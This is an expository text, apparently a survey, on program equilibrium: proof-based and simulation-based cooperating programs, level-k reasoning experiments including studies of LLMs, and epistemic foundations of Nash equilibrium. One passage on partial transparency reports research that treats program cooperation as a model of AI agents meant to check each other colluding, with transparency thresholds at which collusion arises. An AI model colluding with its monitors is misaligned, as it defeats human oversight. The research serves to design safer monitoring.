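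PrudentBot has the same difficulty. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to limited searches with suitable settings, but Critch and colleagues were not sure that all of them would. Duclaux and colleagues gave PrudentBot a single limit for both of its proofs. Whether it then cooperates with itself depends on the open question, because it has to prove within that limit that its own search fails against DefectBot. The unlimited PrudentBot could instead assume that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot still cooperates with itself when searches are limited, but this has not yet been shown for PrudentBot.

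### When programs see only part of each other

A program may know something about its opponent without having its code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over a library of eight programs, concentrated on those that resemble the real opponent in either behaviour or code. A program cooperates if it gives a total probability of at least α to opponents with which it would cooperate. They varied α, the program's caution, and transparency, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. They listed all the equilibria of the resulting prisoner's dilemmas and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. At a caution of 0.8, full cooperation first became an equilibrium when transparency reached 48% under the behavioural measure and 57% under the code measure. At a caution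 of 0.5, the thresholds were 14% and 7%, and at a caution of 1, both were 100%. Every simulated population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except for a few narrow ranges in which they cycled. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation as a model of collusion between AI agents that are meant to check each other, so they see the result as a reason to limit what such agents can learn about one another. These thresholds assume that the unknown short proofs don't exist. If they do exist, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but for cautious programs it also appears and disappears at lower levels.

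### What the programs must share, and what it costs

FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues show that the systems may even contradict each other, provided both can prove everything in some common core that is strong enough for the argument. For example, one FairBot may use Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and the other may add the axiom that it is consistent. Cooperation based on proofs is therefore far less fragile than cooperation based on comparing texts. But a FairBot whose axioms are false can lose even if it reads its opponent's code perfectly. Suppose an opponent cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction. The FairBot that assumes inconsistency will prove that this opponent cooperates, and will cooperate with it. The opponent will defect, and FairBot will get 0.

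A more practical problem is the time the search takes. Critch and colleagues describe a search that goes through every possible text in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, and no computer could get through them. They reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so if both programs start with the proof that they cooperate, they find it in a fraction of a second. This is correct, but the right proof depends on the details of both programs, so the designers would need to agree on some of those details or have a much better general method of search. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between speed and flexibility, and leave open whether two DUPOCs could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer. The Lean work doesn't answer that question, because it proves what the programs would do without running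 their searches. Programs that simulate each other with a small random chance of stopping avoid proof search.

Being able to prove cooperation adds equilibria, but mutual defection remains one even when proofs are free and instant. If one player submits DefectBot, the other can get at most 1, which it gets by submitting DefectBot too. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in definite actions survives in the program game in this way, whatever the programs can see of each other.

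Their simulations give some reason to expect the better outcome. With full transparency and eight programs, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs designed specifically to defect against DUPOC or CUPOD, the share fell to 97.5%. But every starting population contained some DUPOCs, which do better as they become more common, so the simulations provide little evidence about what would happen if everyone submitted DefectBot and one player considered switching to another program.

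Barasz and colleagues asked whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma and answered "no, not yet", mainly because real agents don't exchange code with perfect reliability. They also noted that in games with several good outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem, which proof search does not solve.

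## Stopping the regress after finitely many steps

Proof search can settle a whole chain of predictions at once, but most reasoners have to follow the chain one step at a time. People run out of time or patience, and a program that simulates its opponent has to stop simulating before it can act. Such reasoners can still predict each other, but their predictions depend on how many steps they take and what they assume about the player at the last step.

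### Grounded FairBot

A program that simulates its opponent and copies the result never halts against itself. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small change. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, plays the prisoner's dilemma as follows, where ε is a small probability such as 0.1:

1. With probability ε, it cooperates without simulating anything.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program on its own code and copies the resulting action.

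When two grounded FairBots meet, each will probably simulate the other, the simulated program will probably start a simulation of its own, and so on. But every program in the chain cooperates with probability ε without simulating anything, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, so the program that simulated it also cooperates, and this repeats up the chain to the program that is actually playing.

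Let *D* be the expected number of simulations. With probability ε, the program starts none. Otherwise it starts one, and the simulated program starts *D* more on average. So *D* = (1 − ε)(1 + *D*), which gives *D* = (1 − ε)/ε. This is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01.

In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) calls this back-and-forth a little wasteful, because two proof-based FairBots only need to find one proof. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler (the software that prepares a program to run) could avoid most of the work. It could detect that the two programs will only call each other until one of them stops, draw the length of the chain of calls at random, and work out the result directly. Two grounded FairBots cooperate at any length, so the compiler wouldn't need to run any simulations.

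Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network, but a grounded FairBot only has to run it. The opponent does have to halt, so *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) assumes that all programs halt, or that the rules assign a default action such as defection to those that don't.

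### How the exit selects the outcome

Let *q* be the probability that a grounded FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. It cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise does what the copy does, so

*q* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*.

Subtracting (1 − ε)*q* from both sides gives ε*q* = ε, so *q* is 1 whenever ε is above 0. If ε is 0, as in the original copying program, the equation becomes *q* = *q*. Every probability is then a fixed point, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally consistent. The small chance of acting without a simulation therefore makes the programs halt and leaves only one consistent outcome.

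Only one of the two programs needs such an exit. Suppose Ann submits a grounded FairBot and Bob submits a program that always simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. Bob's program then cooperates with the same probability as Ann's, so her program's probability of cooperating still satisfies the equation above.

The outcome depends on what the programs do at the exit. If both defect there, the equation is *q* = (1 − ε)*q*, and its only solution is 0. If Ann's program cooperates at the exit and Bob's defects, their probabilities of cooperating, *a* and *b*, satisfy *a* = ε + (1 − ε)*b* and *b* = (1 − ε)*a*. With ε at 0.1, Ann's program cooperates with probability 0.53 and Bob's with probability 0.47. Both programs copy their opponents 90% of the time, but they get a poor result because they act differently at the exit, even though exiting is unlikely at each step.

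### When cooperation is a best response

Suppose Ann submits a grounded FairBot, and Bob submits a program that cooperates against it with probability *c*. Ann's program simulates Bob's program on the same input that Bob's program receives in the real game, so Bob's program cannot be more likely to cooperate when simulated. Ann's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating always costs a player 1, and the other player's cooperation is always worth 2 to her. Bob's expected payoff is therefore

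1 − *c* + 2(ε + (1 − ε)*c*) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*c*.

This rises with *c* when ε is below 1/2, so Bob does best by submitting a program that always cooperates with Ann's. Another grounded FairBot does this, so two grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4, and there the equilibrium holds for any ε up to 2/3.

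The same calculation shows that defecting at the exit is unstable. Against a program that copies but defects at the exit, Bob's expected payoff is 1 + (1 − 2ε)*c*. If he submits another such program, both defect and he gets 1. If he submits one that always cooperates, he gets 2 − 2ε, or 1.8 when ε is 0.1, so he would want to switch if he knew which program he faced.

A small ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. Against DefectBot, a grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and gets an average of 1 − ε, while always defecting would get 1. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts this loss by 90% but raises the expected number of simulations against a copy from 9 to 99.

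Oesterheld compares his program, a grounded FairBot, to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program's exit corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking at the previous round. The same method turns any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move into a program that is exactly as exploitable as the strategy. It doesn't cover strategies that also depend on the player's own last move, such as one that repeats its last action after the opponent cooperates and switches after the opponent defects.

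### Meeting other programs

A grounded FairBot also cooperates with a proof-based FairBot, even though the two predict each other by different methods. Oesterheld's note proves this with Löb's theorem. The proof-based program cooperates if there is a proof that the grounded one will. If the proof-based program cooperates, the grounded one certainly does too, since it either cooperates outright or copies the other's move. So if the grounded program's cooperation is provable, it does cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that its cooperation is provable, so both programs cooperate.

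PrudentBot, which cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, needs a small adjustment to cooperate with a grounded FairBot. A grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε even against DefectBot, so it can't be proved to always defect against DefectBot. The two programs cooperate if PrudentBot requires only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least 1 − ε. CliqueBot defects against all of these programs because it cooperates only with copies of itself.

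Grounded FairBots always cooperate with CooperateBot and so get 2 when they could get 3. Filan found this sad. Oesterheld was less sure, because an opponent who understands the game might submit CooperateBot as part of a trap. For example, she could choose at random from a list of programs that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only if you cooperate with the one before it. When your program meets CooperateBot, it can't tell whether this is the real game or a test by the next program on the list. Defecting gains you 1 if the game is real, but if it is a test, you lose the tester's cooperation, which is worth 2. If each program on the list is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before, cooperating is worthwhile when 2(1 − ε) > 1, which again means ε < 1/2.

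This is a good reply if the opponent is an expert. Oesterheld conceded that you should mostly exploit unconditional cooperators in actual tournaments. He guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries in such a tournament would not work, so a program that always cooperates is more likely to be a mistake than a trap.

### Why simulation is harder with three players

The obvious program for three players would cooperate with probability ε and otherwise simulate both of the others. Cooper and colleagues show that this fails. Each program starts an average of 2(1 − ε) simulations, so when ε is 0.1, the expected number grows by a factor of 1.8 at each level. Let *h* be the probability that the process ever halts. It halts immediately with probability ε, and otherwise only if both simulations halt, so

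*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller one is the probability of halting. The chance of halting without any simulations is ε, which is less than ε/(1 − ε), and allowing deeper chains of simulations never raises it above that value. If ε is 0.1, the program halts with probability 1/9 and otherwise runs forever.

Sometimes it is enough to simulate one of the other players, chosen at random. Suppose each of three players can cooperate, which gives everyone 1, or defect, which gives only the defector 2. Each player cooperates without simulating anyone with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of the other two and copies the result. If Ann instead defects with probability *r*, each of the others defects with probability *r*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), either after simulating her or after simulating someone who copied her. Ann gains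 1 by defecting but loses 1 for each other player who defects, so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3.

This method works because the players punish a defector by defecting themselves, which hurts everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues describe another game in which player 1 can punish only by taking 3 from player 2 and giving it to player 3, or the reverse. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 might have defected first, or might have been punishing player 3 for an earlier defection. Player 1 can't tell which from a single simulation, so it would sometimes reward the player who defected first.

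One solution is for each program to decide in advance how deep its simulations will go. The program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. This count is its time step. At time step 0, it acts without simulating anyone. At a later time step, it simulates every program at every earlier time step by giving each simulation the same list with some numbers removed from the start. It then responds to the simulated actions as if they were the previous rounds of a repeated game. A program at time step 3 never runs a chain of more than three simulations, so the programs halt with probability 1.

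The programs halt with probability 1, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite because the number of simulations multiplies at each level. Most of these simulations are duplicates, since with *n* players only *n* different ones exist at each time step. If the programs store and reuse the results, the expected running time is finite and grows no faster than some power of 1/ε.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

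Cooper and colleagues prove what game theorists call a folk theorem for programs that all read the same list of random numbers. These programs can sustain any possible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than her *minimax* payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can.

The result fails if each program has its own private list. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if at least two hire one, everyone gets 9. To punish pirate 1 or pirate 2 effectively, both of the others must hire lawyers, since a defector facing one lawyer still gets 14.

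With a shared list, all the programs are at the same time step, so the other two pirates see a defection together. With private lists, the programs are usually at different time steps. A pirate can then limit her defections to later steps, and the others see them only if they are at even later steps. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever her time step is *t* or later, where *t* is the latest step she reaches with probability at least 3/4. She gains 4 if she escapes punishment and loses only 1 if the others hire lawyers. With these payoffs, pirate 2 can help deter her only if he reaches step *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then he could defect from step *t* + 1 onwards, and to deter him, pirate 1 would have to reach step *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This is impossible, because *t* is the latest step she reaches with that probability.

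The pirates are in the same position as Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider, who each needed one more step than the other. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that use their opponents only by running them cannot sustain full cooperation here, provided they do not punish by refusing to halt. Programs that compare texts can sustain it, but they are more fragile than programs that simulate.

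A folk theorem still holds with private lists if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. The game in which player 1 moves 3 between the other two has this form, and all three players can cooperate in it if ε is below 1/6.

Running more than one simulation also helps. In a trust game, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. The money doubles on the way, and player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2's program keeps everything with probability *g*, player 2 gets an average of (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*) dollars. This is $2.25 when *g* is 1/4, more than the $2 he gets by always returning $4. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2 gets an average of (1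 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*) dollars. This is never more than $2, so he does best by always returning $4. Both programs halt, because player 2's program can return $4 without simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes are possible with private randomness.

### Levels of reasoning in people

Economists use a similar approach, the *level-k* model, to describe people's limited reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't reason strategically and follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Level 0 ends the regress, as the exit does in a grounded FairBot, but each person stops at a definite level instead of tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to stop.

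The usual illustration is a game in which each of many players names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is 50. Level-1 players guess two thirds of that, or 33.3, and level-2 players guess 22.2. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. If the highest guess were above 0, two thirds of the average would be lower than that guess, so whoever made it could improve her chances by guessing lower. Level-*k* guesses approach 0 as *k* grows but remain above 0 for every finite *k*.

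Level-*k* players are overconfident because each believes everyone else reasons exactly one step less. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, a player instead best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels in their true proportions. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of the population at level *k* is proportional to τ^*k*/*k*!, where τ is the average level.

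For example, if τ is 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player. A level-2 player therefore expects 40% of the others to be level-0 players, who guess 50 on average, and 60% to be level-1 players, who guess 33.3. She expects an overall average of 40, so she guesses 26.7. The table compares the two models.

| Level | Level-*k* guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (average level 1.5) |
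|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 |

The main difference is in the bottom row, where the player's reasoning is unlimited. A level-*k* player chooses the equilibrium because she assumes everyone else also reasons without limit. A player in a cognitive hierarchy chooses about 22.3, the best guess against the people actually playing.

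*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* also gives a formula that connects the models by multiplying the weight on a level *d* steps below the player's own by *p*^*d*. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the cognitive hierarchy. As *p* approaches 0, all the weight moves to the level just below, as in level-*k*. When *p* is 1/2, the level-2 player in the example guesses 25.

### The guessing-game experiments

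*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports the experiment that made the guessing game a standard test. Nagel had learned about the game in Roger Guesnerie's game theory class. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes had described a related newspaper competition in which readers pick the face closest to the average preference of all competitors. Keynes's version doesn't reveal how far people reason, because every step of reasoning leads to the same choice. In the guessing game, the average is multiplied by a number other than 1, so different steps lead to different choices.

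Nagel held ten sessions, each with 15 to 18 people who sat far apart in a classroom and could not talk. Three sessions used a multiplier of 1/2, four used 2/3 and three used 4/3. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round received 20 German marks (about $13 at the time). The table shows the first-round averages, with the best guess (the average times the multiplier) and the predictions for levels 1 and 2 when the level-0 guess is 50.

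| Multiplier | Average guess | Best guess | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 4/3 | 60.1 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 88.9 |

When the multiplier was 1/2 or 2/3, nobody guessed 0 in the first round, and only 6% guessed below 10. Almost half of the guesses in these sessions were near the level-1 or level-2 prediction, with few in between. In all ten sessions, only 6% to 10% of guesses were at level 3 or higher. People guessed higher when the multiplier was higher, so they were not choosing at random.

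Guesses fell over the later rounds when the multiplier was below 1, but Nagel found no sign that people were reasoning more deeply. After each round, the players saw the average, which gave them a new starting point. If the last average was 24, a level-2 player guesses 10.7 in the next round without taking more steps than before. When levels are counted from the previous round's average, the most common level was 2 in all four rounds.

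*The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game with an easier calculation and a more obvious starting point. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The natural first idea is to ask for 20. A level-1 player undercuts this by asking for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on.

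More reasoning doesn't lead to an equilibrium in this game, which, as *General Social Agents* (2025) notes, has no Nash equilibrium in definite actions. The best response to any request above 11 is to ask for one less, and the best response to 11 is to go back to 20, so the chain of reasoning repeats every ten steps, in a longer version of the cycle in matching pennies.

The game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which every request a player might make is worth 20 on average. A player who asks for 19 gets 19, plus another 20 if the other player asks for 20, so the chance that the other player asks for 20 must be 5%. Continuing in this way gives probabilities of 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, and 25% each for 16 and 15. In equilibrium, half of all requests would be 16 or 15, which take four or five steps to reach from 20. Arad and Rubinstein found that almost all their subjects used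 at most three levels of reasoning.

### What the levels measure

The predictions of a level-*k* model depend heavily on how the modeller assumes level 0 behaves. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter is at least 3/4 likely to do the same. If level 0 chooses at random, every higher level therefore hunts hare, but if level 0 hunts stag 80% of the time, every higher level hunts stag. A modeller who can pick level 0 after seeing the results can explain either outcome.

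The experiments partly guard against this. Nagel considered the possibility that people start from 100, as they would if they reasoned by ruling out guesses that could never be the best. With a multiplier of 1/2, starting from 100 gives the same series as starting from 50, just one step later. With 2/3 the two series differ, which is one reason she used it. With 4/3, every step from 100 stays at 100, so that starting point can't explain why guesses clustered around 67. A starting point of 50 therefore has support in this game. Arad and Rubinstein tested their own starting point with variants of their game. In one, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive, but subjects did not reason any further. Neither result shows what level 0 would be in a game with no midpoint or obvious first choice.

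Estimated levels also differ between games. In Nagel's sessions at most 10% of guesses were at level 3 or beyond, while Arad and Rubinstein had to allow three levels to cover almost all their subjects. The subjects were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone's depth changes between games, and the easier arithmetic in Arad and Rubinstein's game may account for the gap. But if depth depends on how hard or how profitable the next step is, a level estimated in one game is a poor predictor of the same person's choices in another.

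A shallow guess may also reflect a player's beliefs about other people rather than a limit on her reasoning. In Nagel's sessions with a multiplier of 2/3, a player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost to one who guessed 24. A guess of 24 could have come from someone who could take only two steps, or from someone who understood the game completely and correctly judged that others would not. Nagel describes a higher level as combining more strategic behaviour with the belief that others are more strategic too.

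The two-player version of the guessing game can separate these explanations. With two players and a multiplier of 2/3, the lower guess always wins, because two thirds of the average is closer to it. Guessing 0 is therefore never worse than any other guess, whatever a player believes the opponent will do, so someone who guesses a positive number has probably not seen this. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses this version to identify people with high strategic ability. With more than two players, no such guess exists, so the experimenter has to ask people what they expect of each other or control for those expectations in another way.

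An experimenter can control a language model's beliefs about its opponent by telling it how the opponent reasons. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) does this with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, which play four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9. Against an opponent described as level 3, the correct choice is the level-4 one, so a model's level-2 play can't be explained by its underrating the opponent. In another condition, the model sees only a sample of the opponent's past actions and has to infer the level. Because models may have read about these games in their training data, *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) disguises the description of the two-player guessing game before giving it to language models, and compares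 their play with that of 132 students and 130 professionals. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that larger models reason to greater depth and that a model keeps the same level throughout a repeated game. It suggests that a model may recall a level that suits the type of game instead of working one out for the particular game, in which case its choices would be weak evidence of how many steps it can take.

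## Does common belief in rationality lead to equilibrium?

Level-*k* players miss the equilibrium of the guessing game because they stop reasoning after a few steps. Players who never stop, and who trust each other never to stop, still need not reach a Nash equilibrium. Eddie Dekel, in *Discussion of "Foundations of Game Theory"*, remarks that there seemed to be little awareness of this before 1984. Unlimited reasoning determines what each player does in the prisoner's dilemma, but it rules out no action in matching pennies or the stag hunt.

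### Beliefs about beliefs

A fact is *mutual knowledge* if every player knows it. It is *common knowledge* if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits this definition to Stephen Schiffer and calls it standard. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, count players as knowing whatever they give probability 1, which many people would call belief. In this sense, common knowledge of rationality is the same as common belief in rationality. A player is rational if her action maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs.

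Ann has beliefs about Bob's beliefs about her beliefs, and so on without end, so they can't all be listed. John Harsanyi solved this problem in 1967–68, while studying games in which players don't know each other's payoffs, by giving each player a set of possible *types*. In Aumann and Brandenburger's version, a type consists of an action, a payoff function and a probability distribution over the other player's types. Each of those types has its own distribution over the first player's types, so a short table can specify an endless hierarchy of beliefs.

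Here is an example for matching pennies, in which Ann wants the coins to match and Bob wants them to differ.

| Type | Shows | Is certain that |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 1 | heads | Bob is Bob 1 |
| Bob 1 | heads | Ann is Ann 2 |
| Ann 2 | tails | Bob is Bob 2 |
| Bob 2 | tails | Ann is Ann 1 |

Ann 1 expects Bob to play heads. She thinks he expects tails from her, because he thinks she expects tails from him, and so on through the table. Each type's action is a best response to its belief about the other player's action. So whatever types the players have, both are rational, both are certain that they are both rational, and both are certain that the other is certain of this.

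### One space for every hierarchy

Four types leave out most of the beliefs Ann and Bob could have. To avoid excluding beliefs arbitrarily, a theory needs a space containing all of them.

The construction starts with the set *S* of basic facts the players are unsure about, such as each other's actions. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over *S*. A second-order belief is a joint distribution over *S* and the other player's first-order beliefs, and each higher order adds the other player's beliefs of the order below. Each player's beliefs must agree across orders, so if Ann's first-order belief gives a probability of 0.7 to Bob showing heads, her second-order belief must too. The players must also be certain that each other's beliefs agree in this way, certain that they are both certain of this, and so on.

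Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir (1985) showed that each such hierarchy is equivalent to a single probability distribution over *S* and the other player's entire hierarchy. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a simpler construction in 1993. If *T* is the space of all these hierarchies and Δ(*X*) is the set of probability distributions over *X*, then

*T* = Δ(*S* × *T*),

where the equals sign means that the two spaces match point for point, with nearby points matching nearby points. *T* appears on both sides, so it is a fixed point of an operation that turns one space into another. Game theorists call it the *universal type space*.

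The equation seems to have no solution if a belief is just the set of possibilities that a player doesn't rule out. If Bob has three possible states of mind, Ann could have any of seven beliefs about him, one for each non-empty set of those states. She therefore needs seven states of mind, so Bob needs 127 to have every possible belief about her, and so on. Infinite sets don't help, because by Cantor's theorem every set has more subsets than members. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, use this argument to show that no model can contain a state of mind for every set of the other player's states.

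Probability distributions avoid the problem if the underlying space is well behaved. They assign probabilities only to events built up from simple ones, not to every subset. For example, a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 is fully determined by the probabilities of the intervals from 0 to each fraction. There are only countably many fractions, and there are no more countable lists of real numbers than real numbers. A space with as many points as a line therefore has enough points to pair every distribution over it with a different point.

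### What common belief in rationality implies

*Rationalizability and correlated equilibria* calls an action justifiable if it is optimal given some belief about what the other player will do. An action is *rationalizable* if it is justified by a belief that gives positive probability only to actions that are themselves justified by beliefs of the same kind, and so on. In a finite game, one can find the rationalizable actions by repeatedly removing every action that is never a best response to those that remain, until no more can be removed.

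Douglas Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) and Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984) independently introduced rationalizability. The rationalizable actions are exactly those that rational players can choose under common belief in rationality. If Ann is rational, she doesn't choose an action removed in the first round. If she also believes that Bob is rational, she doesn't choose one removed in the second, and each further level of belief rules out the actions removed in the next round. Conversely, every action that survives is a best response to some belief about the other surviving actions. We can therefore define a type for each surviving action that plays it and holds that belief, as in the table for matching pennies, and rationality is then common belief.

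How much this settles depends on the game:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is never a best response, so the first round leaves only defection.
- In matching pennies, heads is a best response to one side of the coin and tails to the other, for both players. Nothing goes, and any pair of actions can occur.
- In the stag hunt, both actions survive as well, so the hunters may still go after different animals.

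The second round sometimes matters. In Rubinstein's game with three actions for player 1, where no machine could best-respond to every opponent, the first round removes *b* for both players. In the second round, player 1 does best with *a*, so common belief in rationality still leads to (*a*, *a*).

*Rationality and knowledge in game theory* argues that two rational players act alike in the prisoner's dilemma only because each separately finds that defecting is better. Some people argue instead that rational players should cooperate because they will obviously end up doing the same thing. The paper attributes paradoxes of this kind to confusing the conclusions of an analysis with assumptions about behaviour.

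Adding a *common prior* narrows the possibilities. Players have one if all differences between their probabilities come from differences in information. Aumann showed in 1987 that if players have a common prior and are rational in every possible state, their actions follow a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint probability distribution over actions in which a player who learns only her own action has no reason to change it. In matching pennies, Ann shows heads only if (heads, heads) is at least as likely as (heads, tails). The three similar conditions extend this into a chain that returns to (heads, heads), so all four pairs must have probability 1/4. The table of four types has no common prior. In the stag hunt, the hunters can follow a coin toss that they both see, hunting stag on heads and hare on tails. This is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium of the original game,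 where the hunters choose independently.

### Knowing what the other player expects

Aumann and Brandenburger asked what else two players must know to be in a Nash equilibrium. As in the reply to the indifference objection, a mixed strategy here is one player's belief about another's action, which they call a *conjecture*. Their theorem for two players has three premises:

1. Both players know both payoff functions.
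2. Each knows that the other is rational.
3. Each knows the other's conjecture.

The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. Bob knows what Ann expects of him, what her payoffs are, and that she is rational, so any action of hers to which he gives positive probability must be a best response to her conjecture. The same reasoning applies to Ann's conjecture about Bob. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

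Suppose Ann thinks Bob will show heads with probability 0.7. She wants to match him, so she will show heads, and Bob, who knows her conjecture, is certain of this. Ann knows that he is certain, so she should be certain that he will show tails, which contradicts her 0.7. They avoid the contradiction only if each assigns probability 1/2 to the other showing heads.

The theorem depends mainly on its third premise, mutual knowledge of conjectures. In the table of four types, both players know the payoffs and rationality is common belief, but whichever types meet, one of them is wrong about what the other expects. The third premise rules this out. It is also close to what the theory set out to explain, because players who know each other's expectations have already done most of the predicting. The theorem is still informative because it shows that two players don't need an infinite hierarchy of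 knowledge. Many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger in earlier work, had written as if equilibrium theory depended on common knowledge.

With three or more players, the requirements are stronger, because the players must have a common prior and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger show why with a game in which two players play matching pennies and a third, Matt, can bet that the coins will match. If he bets, he gets 3 if they match and nothing if they differ. If he doesn't, he gets 2 for certain. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and he should refuse it. But suppose Matt's information makes him think that the coins will match with probability 3/4, even though each is equally likely to show heads or tails. The bet is then worth 2.25, so he takes it. In their example, all three players are rational, share a common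 prior and know each other's conjectures, and any two of them agree about the third. They are still not in equilibrium, because Matt thinks the coins are correlated.

Players can also be in equilibrium while knowing much less. If each is rational and knows what the other will do, their actions are best responses to each other by definition. In another of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players correctly predict each other's equilibrium actions even though one thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is irrational.

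### A player who tries to deduce her choice

Players could reach equilibrium more often if they reasoned from a stricter criterion than rationality. Hu and Kaneko (2014), in *Undecidability arising from Prediction/Decision Making in an Interdependent Situation*, study such a criterion for two-player games in which only definite actions are available. Their player, here Ann, accepts three rules for what counts as a possible decision:

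- It must be a best response to every decision that she predicts Bob might make.
- She must have at least one prediction about Bob.
- She must believe that Bob predicts it.

Ann also believes that Bob reasons by the same rules, that he believes she does, and so on. Hu and Kaneko express this regress in a finite formula. The formula implies that Ann believes her own rules, that she believes Bob believes his, and that she believes Bob believes the formula holds. Because the last of these consequences contains the formula, one can unfold it forever. Another rule makes it the weakest formula with this property, so it contains only the regress. Other axioms give Ann a similar regress of beliefs about the payoffs and keep her from rejecting decisions without reason.

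The results depend on whether the game's equilibria are *interchangeable*, meaning that if each player picks an action from any equilibrium, the resulting pair is also an equilibrium. If they are, Ann can prove, for each of her actions, either that it is a possible decision or that it isn't. One of Hu and Kaneko's examples shows how much their criterion adds to common belief in rationality:

| | Bob plays *x* | Bob plays *y* | Bob plays *z* |
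|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays *a* | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Ann plays *b* | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Ann plays *c* | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |

*Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's.*

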